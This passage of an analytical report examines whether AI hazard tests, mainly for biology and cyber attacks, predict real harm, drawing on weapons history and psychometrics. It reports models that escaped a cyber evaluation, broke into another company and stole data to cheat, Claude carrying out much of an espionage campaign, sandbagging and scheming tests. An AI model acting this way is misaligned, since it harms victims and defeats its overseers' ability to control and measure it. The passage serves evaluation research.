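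Data on real use can show when a test covers the wrong things. For their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. Of these, 23 were about evading defences, and Guru and colleagues later found that 84% of the banned users had done something of that kind. None of the questions fell under the catalogue's heading for preparing tools and resources, which includes writing malware. Yet 560 of the 832 users turned to Claude to write malware. The mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, because some questions under other headings also involve malicious code. Nobody could make this comparison for biology, because there is no list of what hundreds of attackers asked for.

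### GTG-1002 and the campaigns that followed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and suspects is state-sponsored. Guru and colleagues report that the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to open-source software for testing network security, then had Claude carry out large parts of the operation. Claude ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and people intervened at only a few key moments. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

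If the account is accurate, a model did in the real world much of what cyber tests had been measuring in simulation. But the evidence of how much Claude did comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, but it used its own scoring method, which it published seven months after disclosing the campaign. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from the standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. The group differed from those users in chaining the steps together with little human help, and the catalogue has no entry for that. The group also used existing security tools, and a skilled team might have broken into the same targets without AI, perhaps more slowly. Nobody has measured how much more slowly, so the uplift from AI is unknown.

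By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. A single French-speaking activist used stolen access keys to take about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. A Russian espionage group built a system that checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer detected it.

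These cases are far stronger evidence than a banned account with no known target because they have real victims. Outsiders can also sometimes check parts of them. For example, Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method of theft that the Russian group also used. But it is still unclear how much of the damage would have happened without AI. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it also says that criminals were already scouring the internet for ways into networks before AI. ShinyHunters was also already known for large thefts. Estimating how much of the damage was new would require data on similar groups that did not use AI.

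### Simulated networks and real ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Longer tasks bring tests closer to real operations. On a cyber range, a practice network built to resemble an organisation's systems, a model may have to find a way in, gain privileges and move from machine to machine to reach its target. Failure at any stage can end the attempt, so an evaluator learns more from success on a range than from correct answers to separate questions.

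A range still differs from the networks that criminals attack. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, which the attackers gathered on a large scale or obtained by deceiving employees. A range that starts the model inside the network omits this step. If nobody defends the range, a model doesn't need to avoid detection, whereas the Russian group worked hard to stay undetected. A range could also be harder than a real attack, because a criminal who meets a well-defended company can move on to another, while a model on a range usually has to attack the target it is given.

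OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 models in one of its internal cyber evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved across systems and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS notes that other advanced models have since escaped from controlled cyber tests.

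The Hugging Face incident resolves much of the doubt about whether models can do against a live company's defences what they do in simulated tests, at least for those models and that target, since nobody had simplified the network for them. It is much weaker evidence about crime. The models belonged to a developer that was paying for the computing and had set them to work on cyber problems, and they gained help with a test. A criminal has to get access to such a model, get past its safeguards, choose victims worth attacking and turn the stolen data into money. The incident supports the link between a test score and what a model can do. Estimating actual harm also requires knowing how many people will use that ability, and for what, which the incident does not show.

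### Whether scores rose before attacks changed

Events in cyber security fit the idea that test scores give early warning. Models improved on cyber tests, then Anthropic reported a largely autonomous campaign in November 2025, and within a year it was reporting similar methods among many kinds of attacker. But most of the evidence for this pattern comes from a single company, and almost anything that grew between 2023 and 2026 would arguably fit as well, including the number of investigators AI companies employ. Capability tests also appear to have failed so far as a warning of phishing, since studies demonstrated the capability but the count of attacks stayed flat.

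A better check would compare kinds of attack. Suppose tests show a large improvement in one skill, such as writing code to exploit new vulnerabilities, and none in another. Researchers record a prediction that attacks using the first skill will grow faster. Over the next year, recorded attacks of the first kind rise from 100 to 210 and those of the second kind from 100 to 150. If detection improved equally for both, it cancels out, and the growth factor for the first kind is 1.4 times that for the second. The counts should come from victims, insurers or police, because a developer that sees a model improve at a skill is likely to watch more closely for misuse of that skill, which would raise its own counts. Safeguards would have the opposite effect by suppressing the predicted attacks.

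### What carries over to biology

Some lessons from cyber security should hold for any hazard test. A skill matters little if something else limits attackers, as seems to have been the case with phishing. People who want to misuse a model go where the safeguards are weakest, as scientists and resellers did in the biological cases.

Attempts at biological attacks are much rarer than attempts at cyber attacks, so a change in their rate is harder to detect. If AI doubled the number of serious intrusions from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, anyone with a complete count would notice within a week or two. If AI doubled the annual chance of a biological attack from 0.3% to 0.6%, nobody could detect the change for centuries. Cyber criminals can also fail and try again many times, so even a small improvement in their tools affects the totals, while someone planning a biological attack may try only once.

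Cyber attacks also differ from biological attacks in the physical steps they require. CSIS notes that a model can work directly with code and networks, and that entire cyber operations happen online, while dangerous work in biology depends on materials and laboratories. A test in which a model breaks into a system on its own is nearly the same as the harmful act, but giving correct advice about an experiment is only part of what a biological attack requires. Even if the evidence that cyber scores predict cyber attacks became strong, it would therefore lend only modest support to tests of biological knowledge.

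Feedback is also much faster in software. The Russian group's system could detect at once whether a security product had caught its malware and then try again, whereas an experiment with a biological virus can take days or weeks and may fail for reasons nobody can identify. This delay also affects evaluators, who can check a prediction about cyber attacks within a year but may have to wait longer to check one about a biological project.

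The rocket builders in Yemen fall somewhere in between. They used Claude for software, but they also had to build and fire a rocket. Their field test appears to have failed, and Anthropic learned of it because they asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Someone struggling with a dangerous experiment might ask for help too, which would reveal the attempt and how far it had got. Developers could count such requests on services that somebody monitors and publish the totals.

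## Past weapons programmes and attacks

A few governments and groups tried to build biological weapons before AI chatbots existed, and researchers have identified where some of them failed. Evaluators can use these cases to test today's hazard proxies retrospectively, by finding the steps at which past efforts failed or succeeded and checking whether the proxies measure the ability to get past those steps. A high score is weak evidence of danger unless the proxy covers at least one of the bottlenecks that stopped earlier attackers, and even then it does not by itself establish uplift.

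Evaluators have little data from past attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a study that counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, also ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet uncovered, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult worked on two agents and released large amounts of the material it produced in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to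 have fallen ill.

Bleek thinks the cult most probably never obtained a dangerous form of either agent. Its chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked the practical experience with bacteria that the work required. The cult released one of its products even though mice exposed to it had shown no ill effects. In late 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Fearing a raid, the cult dismantled its facilities, and it did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

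Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack is a useful comparison because it succeeded, injuring more than 5,500 people (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). The same leaders and money produced a working chemical weapon but no working biological one, so bad management can't fully explain the biological failure. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines both programmes using accounts from key insiders. At the launch of its first edition, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The comparison is rough because the two programmes relied on different specialists.

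### The Soviet programme

Righetti cites an estimate that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons, several hundred times Aum's outlay. It produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and tested several types of biological bomb, but the programme achieved less than its budget would suggest. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a published debate about a book on such programmes, the book's author points out that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier. The Soviet programme continued illegally for two decades after a 1972 treaty banned these weapons. It expanded enormously in that time but never turned genetically engineered agents into weapons.

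That author is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists from another institute. Veterans of the American programme told her they had needed about two decades, having started with nobody to teach them.

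Moving production of a finished weapon to a new site was also slow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute sent detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon, and the result differed from the original. Its staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three years.

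### The 2001 anthrax letters

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and Congress. Five people died, more than in any other biological terrorist attack in the study that Righetti cites. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. If they were right, one person carried out the attack, and his job had given him the training, equipment and access that Aum lacked. He would have needed little extra money or time, and the main barrier would have been that almost nobody in his position wanted to carry out such an attack.

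The letters do not show that one person could carry out a much larger attack. Righetti calculates that they contained about 1/20,000 of the anthrax in a 1993 US government scenario with at least 130,000 deaths, and he thinks it plausible that only groups with substantial resources could carry out an attack on that scale.

### Which tests would register these barriers

| Barrier in the past case | A test that could register it | Tests that would miss it |
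|---|---|---|
| Aum could not tell, or did not care, that its material was harmless | Written troubleshooting questions, in part | Textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge |
| Aum's chief biologist lacked practice with bacteria | A trial in which people do the laboratory work themselves | Any written test |
| A Soviet factory struggled to reproduce another site's process | A trial lasting months, in an unfamiliar facility, that includes production of something harmless | Written tests and short laboratory trials |
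| Soviet secrecy, rivalry and false reporting slowed learning | A long exercise with a whole team | Tests of one model or one user |
| Few people with access and skill want to attack (the 2001 letters) | None; vetting and intelligence work bear on this | All tests of AI capability |

The most common tests fall mainly in the right-hand column. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published by June 2025 and found that the companies' tests did not capture physical skill and covered access to laboratories and equipment marginally at best. They rate the Virology Capabilities Test well above LAB-Bench and WMDP because it targets tacit knowledge. But Aum struggled with bacteria, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that expertise with one agent transfers poorly to another. A model's virology score might therefore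 be a poor guide to whether it could have helped Aum.

It is also unclear whether Aum would have used good advice. A chatbot could have told its members that unharmed mice meant their biological agent probably did not work, but they had seen the mice and carried on. A more rational group might have taken the advice and put its effort into chemical weapons sooner. AI would then have made the group more dangerous, but a biology test would not have detected the increased danger.

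### The argument that skill and organisation decided outcomes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that gathering the right information and experts has never guaranteed a weapon. Success also depended on how a programme organised its work, who managed it and whether its people could learn from one another. Her later book applies this argument to the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and to Aum Shinrikyo.

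Part of the argument concerns tacit knowledge. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, and some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. In the podcast she gives an example from laser research. During the Cold War, Western scientists could not match the measurements that Soviet colleagues reported for sapphire, and suspected them of making up the numbers. Later a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory his method, which involved greasing a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. His hosts still needed about a year to match his results. A chatbot could pass on the skin-oil tip if somebody had written it down, but the hosts would still have needed to practise.

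Secrecy makes all of this harder. To avoid detection, a programme separates its staff and limits what each of them knows, which stops them from solving problems together. It may choose people for loyalty over competence, as Iraq did. Even a police visit about an unrelated matter can set it back, as happened to Aum in a land fraud case.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument to AI. She argues that novices cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that correct instructions do not give them the skill to carry out the work or adapt it to their own laboratory. Experts can judge the advice better but still must check it by experiment. She also objects that most assessments cover only the design of an agent, although production, stabilisation and delivery each require different skills. If she is right, written tests measure the kind of knowledge that past programmes found easiest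 to obtain.

Her interviews offer some support for this. She asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he kept adding things they would need to know, and he eventually concluded that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted similarly. Specialists may therefore underestimate difficulties they overcame long ago. However, listing every step of a familiar task makes it sound hard, and she already had a view before the interviews.

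### Replies to the argument

The reviewers in Eden and colleagues admired the book but disputed what counts as failure. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk, which might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Armies want weapons that are predictable and spare their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people needs neither property, so a programme that fell short of military requirements might still have been good enough for a terrorist. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident with an unfinished agent. She counts a weapon as working only if it has a means of delivery and can cause mass casualties.

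Hymans's point seems more relevant to AI risk, because a developer worries about deaths rather than military usefulness. But it doesn't mean the task is easy, since the leaked material came from a large state facility.

Hymans also asked how such a badly run programme had achieved anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits some facility directors and political figures who worked around the system. That is plausible, but it makes her theory harder to test, because she can attribute successes to good local management and failures to bad management. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, noted that the Soviet programme's many problems make it a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. A better-run programme might have succeeded.

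Other writers think the old barriers have fallen. Lynn Eden, who introduced the debate, asked whether the argument would hold for the gene-editing tools that appeared as the book was being finished. Righetti notes that a World Health Organization working group judged in 2015 that a skilled technician, or undergraduates working with viruses, could recreate one dangerous virus with sustained effort. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, writes that language models can now help substitute for tacit knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, titled part of its interview with the researcher Richard Moulange "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". The preceding part covers AI-designed viruses that infected bacteria in the laboratory. Designing them was an impressive advance, but design problems do not explain why Aum failed or why the factory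 in Kazakhstan took five years.

Brent and McKelvey challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The man was evidently Anders Behring Breivik. His manifesto also advocated the use of anthrax, though Bleek reports no evidence that Breivik ever obtained any. His case is good evidence that a determined amateur can master difficult chemistry, but Danzig's contrast between chemistry and biology makes it much weaker evidence about work with living organisms.

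### How much a handful of cases can support

Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the 2001 letters. Neither caused mass casualties. Treat them as two independent attempts, each with the same chance $p$ of doing so. As with the yearly attack rate, the upper bound comes from setting the chance of no success to 5%:

$(1-p)^2 = 0.05$, so $p \approx 0.78$

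Two failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of more than 75%. If the sender of the letters was not attempting mass casualties, only one case remains and the upper bound on the success rate rises to 95%. The detailed accounts of why Aum failed are far more informative than these bounds, but they describe one unusual group, whose members also looked into earthquake machines. Bleek thinks later groups might be less inept.

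An attempt that fails early also gives little evidence about the later steps. Aum probably never had a dangerous agent, so nobody saw whether it could have produced or spread one. Bleek expects that it would have failed at those stages too, but he infers this from its crude equipment. Counting failures at each step would also mislead, because fewer groups reach the later steps. Suppose 100 groups try, 90 fail at the first step, and nine of the remaining ten fail at the second. The first step would have ten times as many failures, although each step stopped nine in ten of the groups that reached it.

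The known cases are also a biased sample. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings in 1993, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the nerve gas attack two years later. If the cult had disbanded in 1994, its biological attacks might never have come to light. Other failures are probably missing from the record, which would make biological attacks look easier than they are. Competent programmes may also be missing because they are better at hiding, which would make such weapons look harder to build. Nobody knows which gap is larger. The record is incomplete even for Aum, because it relies heavily on what members remembered years later, some of them on death row.

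All of these cases also predate capable AI. They give good reason to think that hands-on skill, scaling up from a sample to production, and organising in secret have been real bottlenecks, because these problems recur in programmes with very different budgets. But they cannot show how much AI eases any of them. Suppose a lack of practical skill stops 99 of every 100 novice groups. The historical cases are consistent with AI coaching that gets one of those 99 through, which would double the success rate from 1% to 2%, and with coaching that gets 49 through, which would raise it fiftyfold, to 50%.

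AI could also make a weapons programme easier to organise. If one person with a capable model could do the work of several specialists, there would be fewer people to coordinate and keep quiet. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that any individual can hold all the knowledge required, but her evidence comes from teams that worked without AI. She proposes observing what scientists who use AI in their experiments can and cannot do with it. That would show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills, but researchers would also have to observe novices to find out whether it can make up for a lack of those skills.

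## Validating a test from its content and its internal structure

Past weapons programmes suggest where attackers get stuck, but they cannot show that a model with a high test score would help anyone past those points. Psychologists in the 1950s had a similar problem with tests of traits such as anxiety. No single outcome defines anxiety the way a supervisor's rating can define job performance, so they had no adequate criterion to check the scores against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that psychologists instead write down a theory of the trait, work out what it predicts about the scores, and test those predictions.

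In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a new test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with class and career aims, so the anxiety interpretation becomes much more plausible. They call the set of linked claims behind such predictions a nomological network.

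A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the trait, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been poor. For example, models do well on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet they gave novices no significant uplift in a 153-person laboratory trial, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This mismatch alone does not show whether the test measures something other than troubleshooting or, even if it does measure troubleshooting, whether novices failed for other reasons or the trial didn't give them a fair chance to use the help.

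A test can also become more trusted than the judgments first used to check it. People first found thermometers credible because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. We now trust thermometers over that sense because their readings fit many other observations, such as the melting points of materials. Hazard tests might one day be trusted over the experts who now vouch for them, but only if their scores predict many different observations. Cronbach and Meehl insist on this, warning that "Rationalization is not construct validation." In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychology researchers have followed their advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

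### From a score to a claim about novices

Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A test can support one inference but not another. For example, Ho and Berg consider a low score on a biology test a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call high scores highly ambiguous.

The American psychologist Samuel Messick took this further in the late 1980s. He argued that all evidence about a test, including its content and its correlations, bears on a single judgment about whether the scores justify the conclusions and actions based on them. On this view, a virology test could be valid for ranking models by their knowledge but not yet for deciding which of them to withhold. Cronbach and Meehl had similarly thought that, until the evidence was available, a test should at best suggest conclusions for other evidence to confirm.

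Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, turned the idea into a procedure. The evaluator writes out every claim that lies between the score and the conclusion, then looks for evidence on each, with most effort on the doubtful ones. For the conclusion "this score means the model could help a novice past a bottleneck", the chain might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
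|---|---|
| The grader marked the model's answers correctly | Comparison with independent human graders |
| The model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind | Results on unpublished questions |
| The score mainly reflects troubleshooting skill | Correlations with other tests; analysis of single questions |
| Lack of that skill stops most novices at some step | Threat models and past cases |
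| A novice could get the help from the model and act on it | Trials with people |
| The novice could not have got the same help elsewhere | Trials with a comparison group |

Even the claim that a test is graded accurately needs more support. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, built software to mark models' laboratory instructions and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. A model's score can also differ greatly from the score of a person using it. Hindustan Times reports that novices with a model's help scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

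An evaluator might be 90% confident in each of the first four claims, given that the ones before it hold, and 50% confident in each of the last two. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

$0.9^4 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.16$

If further work on the test made the first four claims certain, the total would rise only to 0.25. These figures are invented, but it is generally better to work on the weakest claims, and evidence from the questions and answers mostly concerns the earlier ones.

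The chain also depends on who the user is. SecureBio gave an unreleased model four question-and-answer tests, reported record scores, and concluded that the potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. Experts are better able than novices to act on advice, so this conclusion depends less on the fifth claim in the table. Someone who cited the same scores as evidence about novices would also need to defend that claim.

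### What the questions cover

Test writers usually begin by asking experts to check the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Experts curated its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to widely circulated tests. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with coaching. If coaching raises a pupil's score without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

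Expert review can establish that a test's questions are correct and realistic, but such questions may not cover a bottleneck. Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI found that the common tests differ greatly in this respect. In one part of LAB-Bench, models have to spot errors that the test's writers inserted into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what real difficulty those questions represent. Many WMDP questions resemble science quiz questions, possibly because the test's writers wanted a tool for making models forget hazardous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to covering what might stop a novice, because the answers to its questions are hard to find online.

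Ho and Berg think critics may overstate how much it matters that written tests leave out physical skill. Virologists do not seem to rate hands-on skill far above the other barriers, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Ho and Berg accept that settling the question would take laboratory trials.

Outsiders can judge a test's content only if they can see its questions or tasks. In the model reports that Ho and Berg read, published question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies gave few details of most of the others. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, for instance, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. The group with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. The threshold might make sense on a scale that goes above 100%,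 but Anthropic didn't publish the scale.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, derive their questions from an analysis of what an attack requires. They divide an attack into broad categories of activity, each category into elements, and each element into tasks. For each task, they list what an adversary might need to know and then write the prompts to give a model. Evaluators can trace each prompt to its task and total the results by task.

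The grouping matters because models with the same total score can differ in how dangerous they are. In a test with 40 questions, five on each of eight tasks, one model might answer ten correctly, scattered across all eight tasks, and so give complete help with none of them. Another might correctly answer all the questions on two tasks and no others. Both score 25%, but only the second could guide someone through a whole task. Ackerman and colleagues make this point about tests of tacit knowledge. It weakens Ho and Berg's claim that low scores are reassuring, because a low total is reassuring only if the correct answers do not cluster where they would help most.

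Ackerman and colleagues also include steps that are not strictly biological, such as keeping the project secret, and they allow for attackers with different levels of skill. A small extremist cell and a state would ask very different questions. Including less skilled attackers makes the test harder to interpret, because their questions may be identical to those of harmless beginners. Ackerman and colleagues also want tests to cover the decision to attack. Access to a model could make someone more confident of success and so more willing to try. This could happen even if the model's advice were wrong, and a test that counts correct answers would then not detect the added danger.

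The pilot version covers only bacteria, so it leaves out the viruses that dominate worries about pandemics. Ackerman and colleagues also acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who writes such tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the writers have to rely on deduction and a few past cases. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also notes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify. A careful hierarchy of tasks therefore ensures that a test covers what experts believe an attack involves, but those experts could be wrong about which tasks are hard.

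### Whether hazard scores go together

If two tests measure the same skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and a correlation of this kind is called convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence shows that the scores do not merely reflect some other quality. For AI models, the obvious alternative explanation is general ability, since better models tend to score higher in law, mathematics and virology alike.

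Researchers can separate the two by asking how closely hazard tests A and B agree among models of equal general ability G. The partial correlation gives an estimate:

$r_{AB \cdot G} = \dfrac{r_{AB} - r_{AG}\,r_{BG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AG}^2)(1-r_{BG}^2)}}$

If two hazard tests correlate at 0.85 and each correlates at 0.9 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is only 0.21, so little of their agreement is specific to hazardous skills. If each instead correlates at 0.6 with general ability, the partial correlation is 0.77, so the tests share something that general ability does not explain.

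A hazard test whose scores closely match general ability could still measure how dangerous a model is. If novices mostly need a patient adviser who reasons well, then general ability is what makes a model dangerous. But the developer would then learn little from the hazard test that a general test had not already shown.

A test's label can be misleading, as published correlations between tests of safe behaviour show. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared eight tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. They ran up to 192 models and used 134 of them for the correlations. Two of the refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, so they rank models in nearly the same order. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests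 that look harmful, so averaging the three scores would partly cancel out the differences between models.

A single underlying trait explained 47% of the variation between models, and three traits explained 77%. The tests did not group according to what they were meant to measure. Of five tests meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, three grouped together, one grouped with a test of truthfulness, and one, AdvBench, grouped with a test about health. AdvBench and the health test both use software that looks for set phrases in the answers, so part of that link may come from the scoring method. Similarly, two multiple-choice biology tests could agree partly because some models are good at eliminating wrong options.

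These figures concern how models behave, so evaluators cannot use them to estimate how closely biology scores follow general ability. But they show why evaluators should measure the correlations before treating several hazard tests as independent support for one conclusion. Cronbach and Meehl likewise give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to several about similar ones.

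A theory does not always predict strong correlations between tests. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models withhold biological information, which is separate from what they know, so a weak correlation between its scores and scores on a knowledge test would not count against either test.

### What single questions reveal

Item response theory, which examiners use for admissions tests such as the GRE, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

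$P(\theta) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has an even chance. The discrimination $a$ is how sharply the chance rises around that point. How much a question tells us about a model's ability is its information, $a^2 P(1-P)$. For a question with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the curve runs as follows:

| Ability of the model | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
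|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

This question separates a model of ability 0 from one of ability 2 very well, but it hardly separates 3 from 4, because both almost always get it right. A question of the same difficulty but lower discrimination, $a = 0.5$, has a maximum information of 0.0625, so it would take 16 of them to measure a model of ability 1 as precisely as this question does.

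*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) applied this method to biology tests. Many tasks no longer give useful information, but a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

Averages can hide such gains. If every recent model correctly answers the same 90 of 100 questions, a new model that answers six of the remaining ten instead of two raises the total only from 92% to 96%, even though it triples the score on the questions that still distinguish between models. Ellison and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to dismiss small improvements on nearly saturated tests. But the word "theorized" is important, because item response theory can establish that a task is hard for models, while the task's relevance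 to an attack still depends on a threat model.

A task can be easy for AI models but hard for novices working without AI. If every model now performs a task perfectly, it cannot help to rank them, but it might be the one at which novices fail without AI. An evaluator who dropped it as uninformative would rank the models more efficiently but assess the risk less accurately.

This method is also hard to apply to models because there are few of them and many questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions, and tested those questions on the other half. On AdvBench, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

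The method can also help detect sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. This matters for rule-out, where a developer takes a low score to mean that a capability is absent. If a model fails easy questions but answers hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable for any level of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models that had been told to underperform selectively, and caught at least 80% of cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. Models that held back evenly on every question were harder to catch because they looked like ordinary models with lower ability. In an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers add that models trained to sandbag would probably be harder to detect than models told to do so.

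### A proxy checked against a harder proxy

Evaluators seldom get to check whether results on one test predict results on another that is closer to the danger. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports one such check, though it concerns deception by AI systems. In May 2024, Apollo wrote "precursor" tests for abilities that scheming would require, such as reasoning about oneself and what others know. In December it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model encounters evidence that its assigned goal conflicts with what its developers or users want, and may deceive them to pursue it. Apollo then ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test.

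The precursors predicted the scheming scores weakly to moderately, depending on the analysis. Apollo also looked for precursor scores below which no model would score above a given level on scheming. The threshold pairs that missed few models often held almost trivially. Apollo judged the reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

Each test came in easy, medium and hard versions. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks. The easy version explains the filter. In the hard version, the model must notice unprompted that something is altering its output. Even very capable models often fail to check for this, and so they score zero. When nearly every model scores zero, the scores hardly vary, so there is little to correlate with other measures. The count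 of attacks has much the same problem. The content of the hard tasks looked reasonable when Apollo wrote them, and the flaw became clear only in hindsight.

General ability correlated at 0.816 with the precursors and at 0.412 with the scheming tests. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that goes with general ability, about 67% and 17%. The precursors may therefore have measured mostly how capable a model was, while scheming depended on something more. However, with 22 models the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.60 to 0.92 and 0 to 0.71, and they overlap. (This treats the models as independent, though models from the same developer are often alike.)

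Apollo describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper and sees flaws in both sets of tests. The scheming tests also measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and a test of ability alone can't be expected to predict its tendencies. Biology tests might predict better, since answering troubleshooting questions and troubleshooting in a laboratory both depend on ability. But Apollo had an easier task than biology evaluators do, because it wrote both sets of tests, used similar settings for them, and compared the same models on each. It recommends measuring the capability of interest directly wherever possible, which in biology would mean watching people do laboratory work.

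### Two worlds with the same test results

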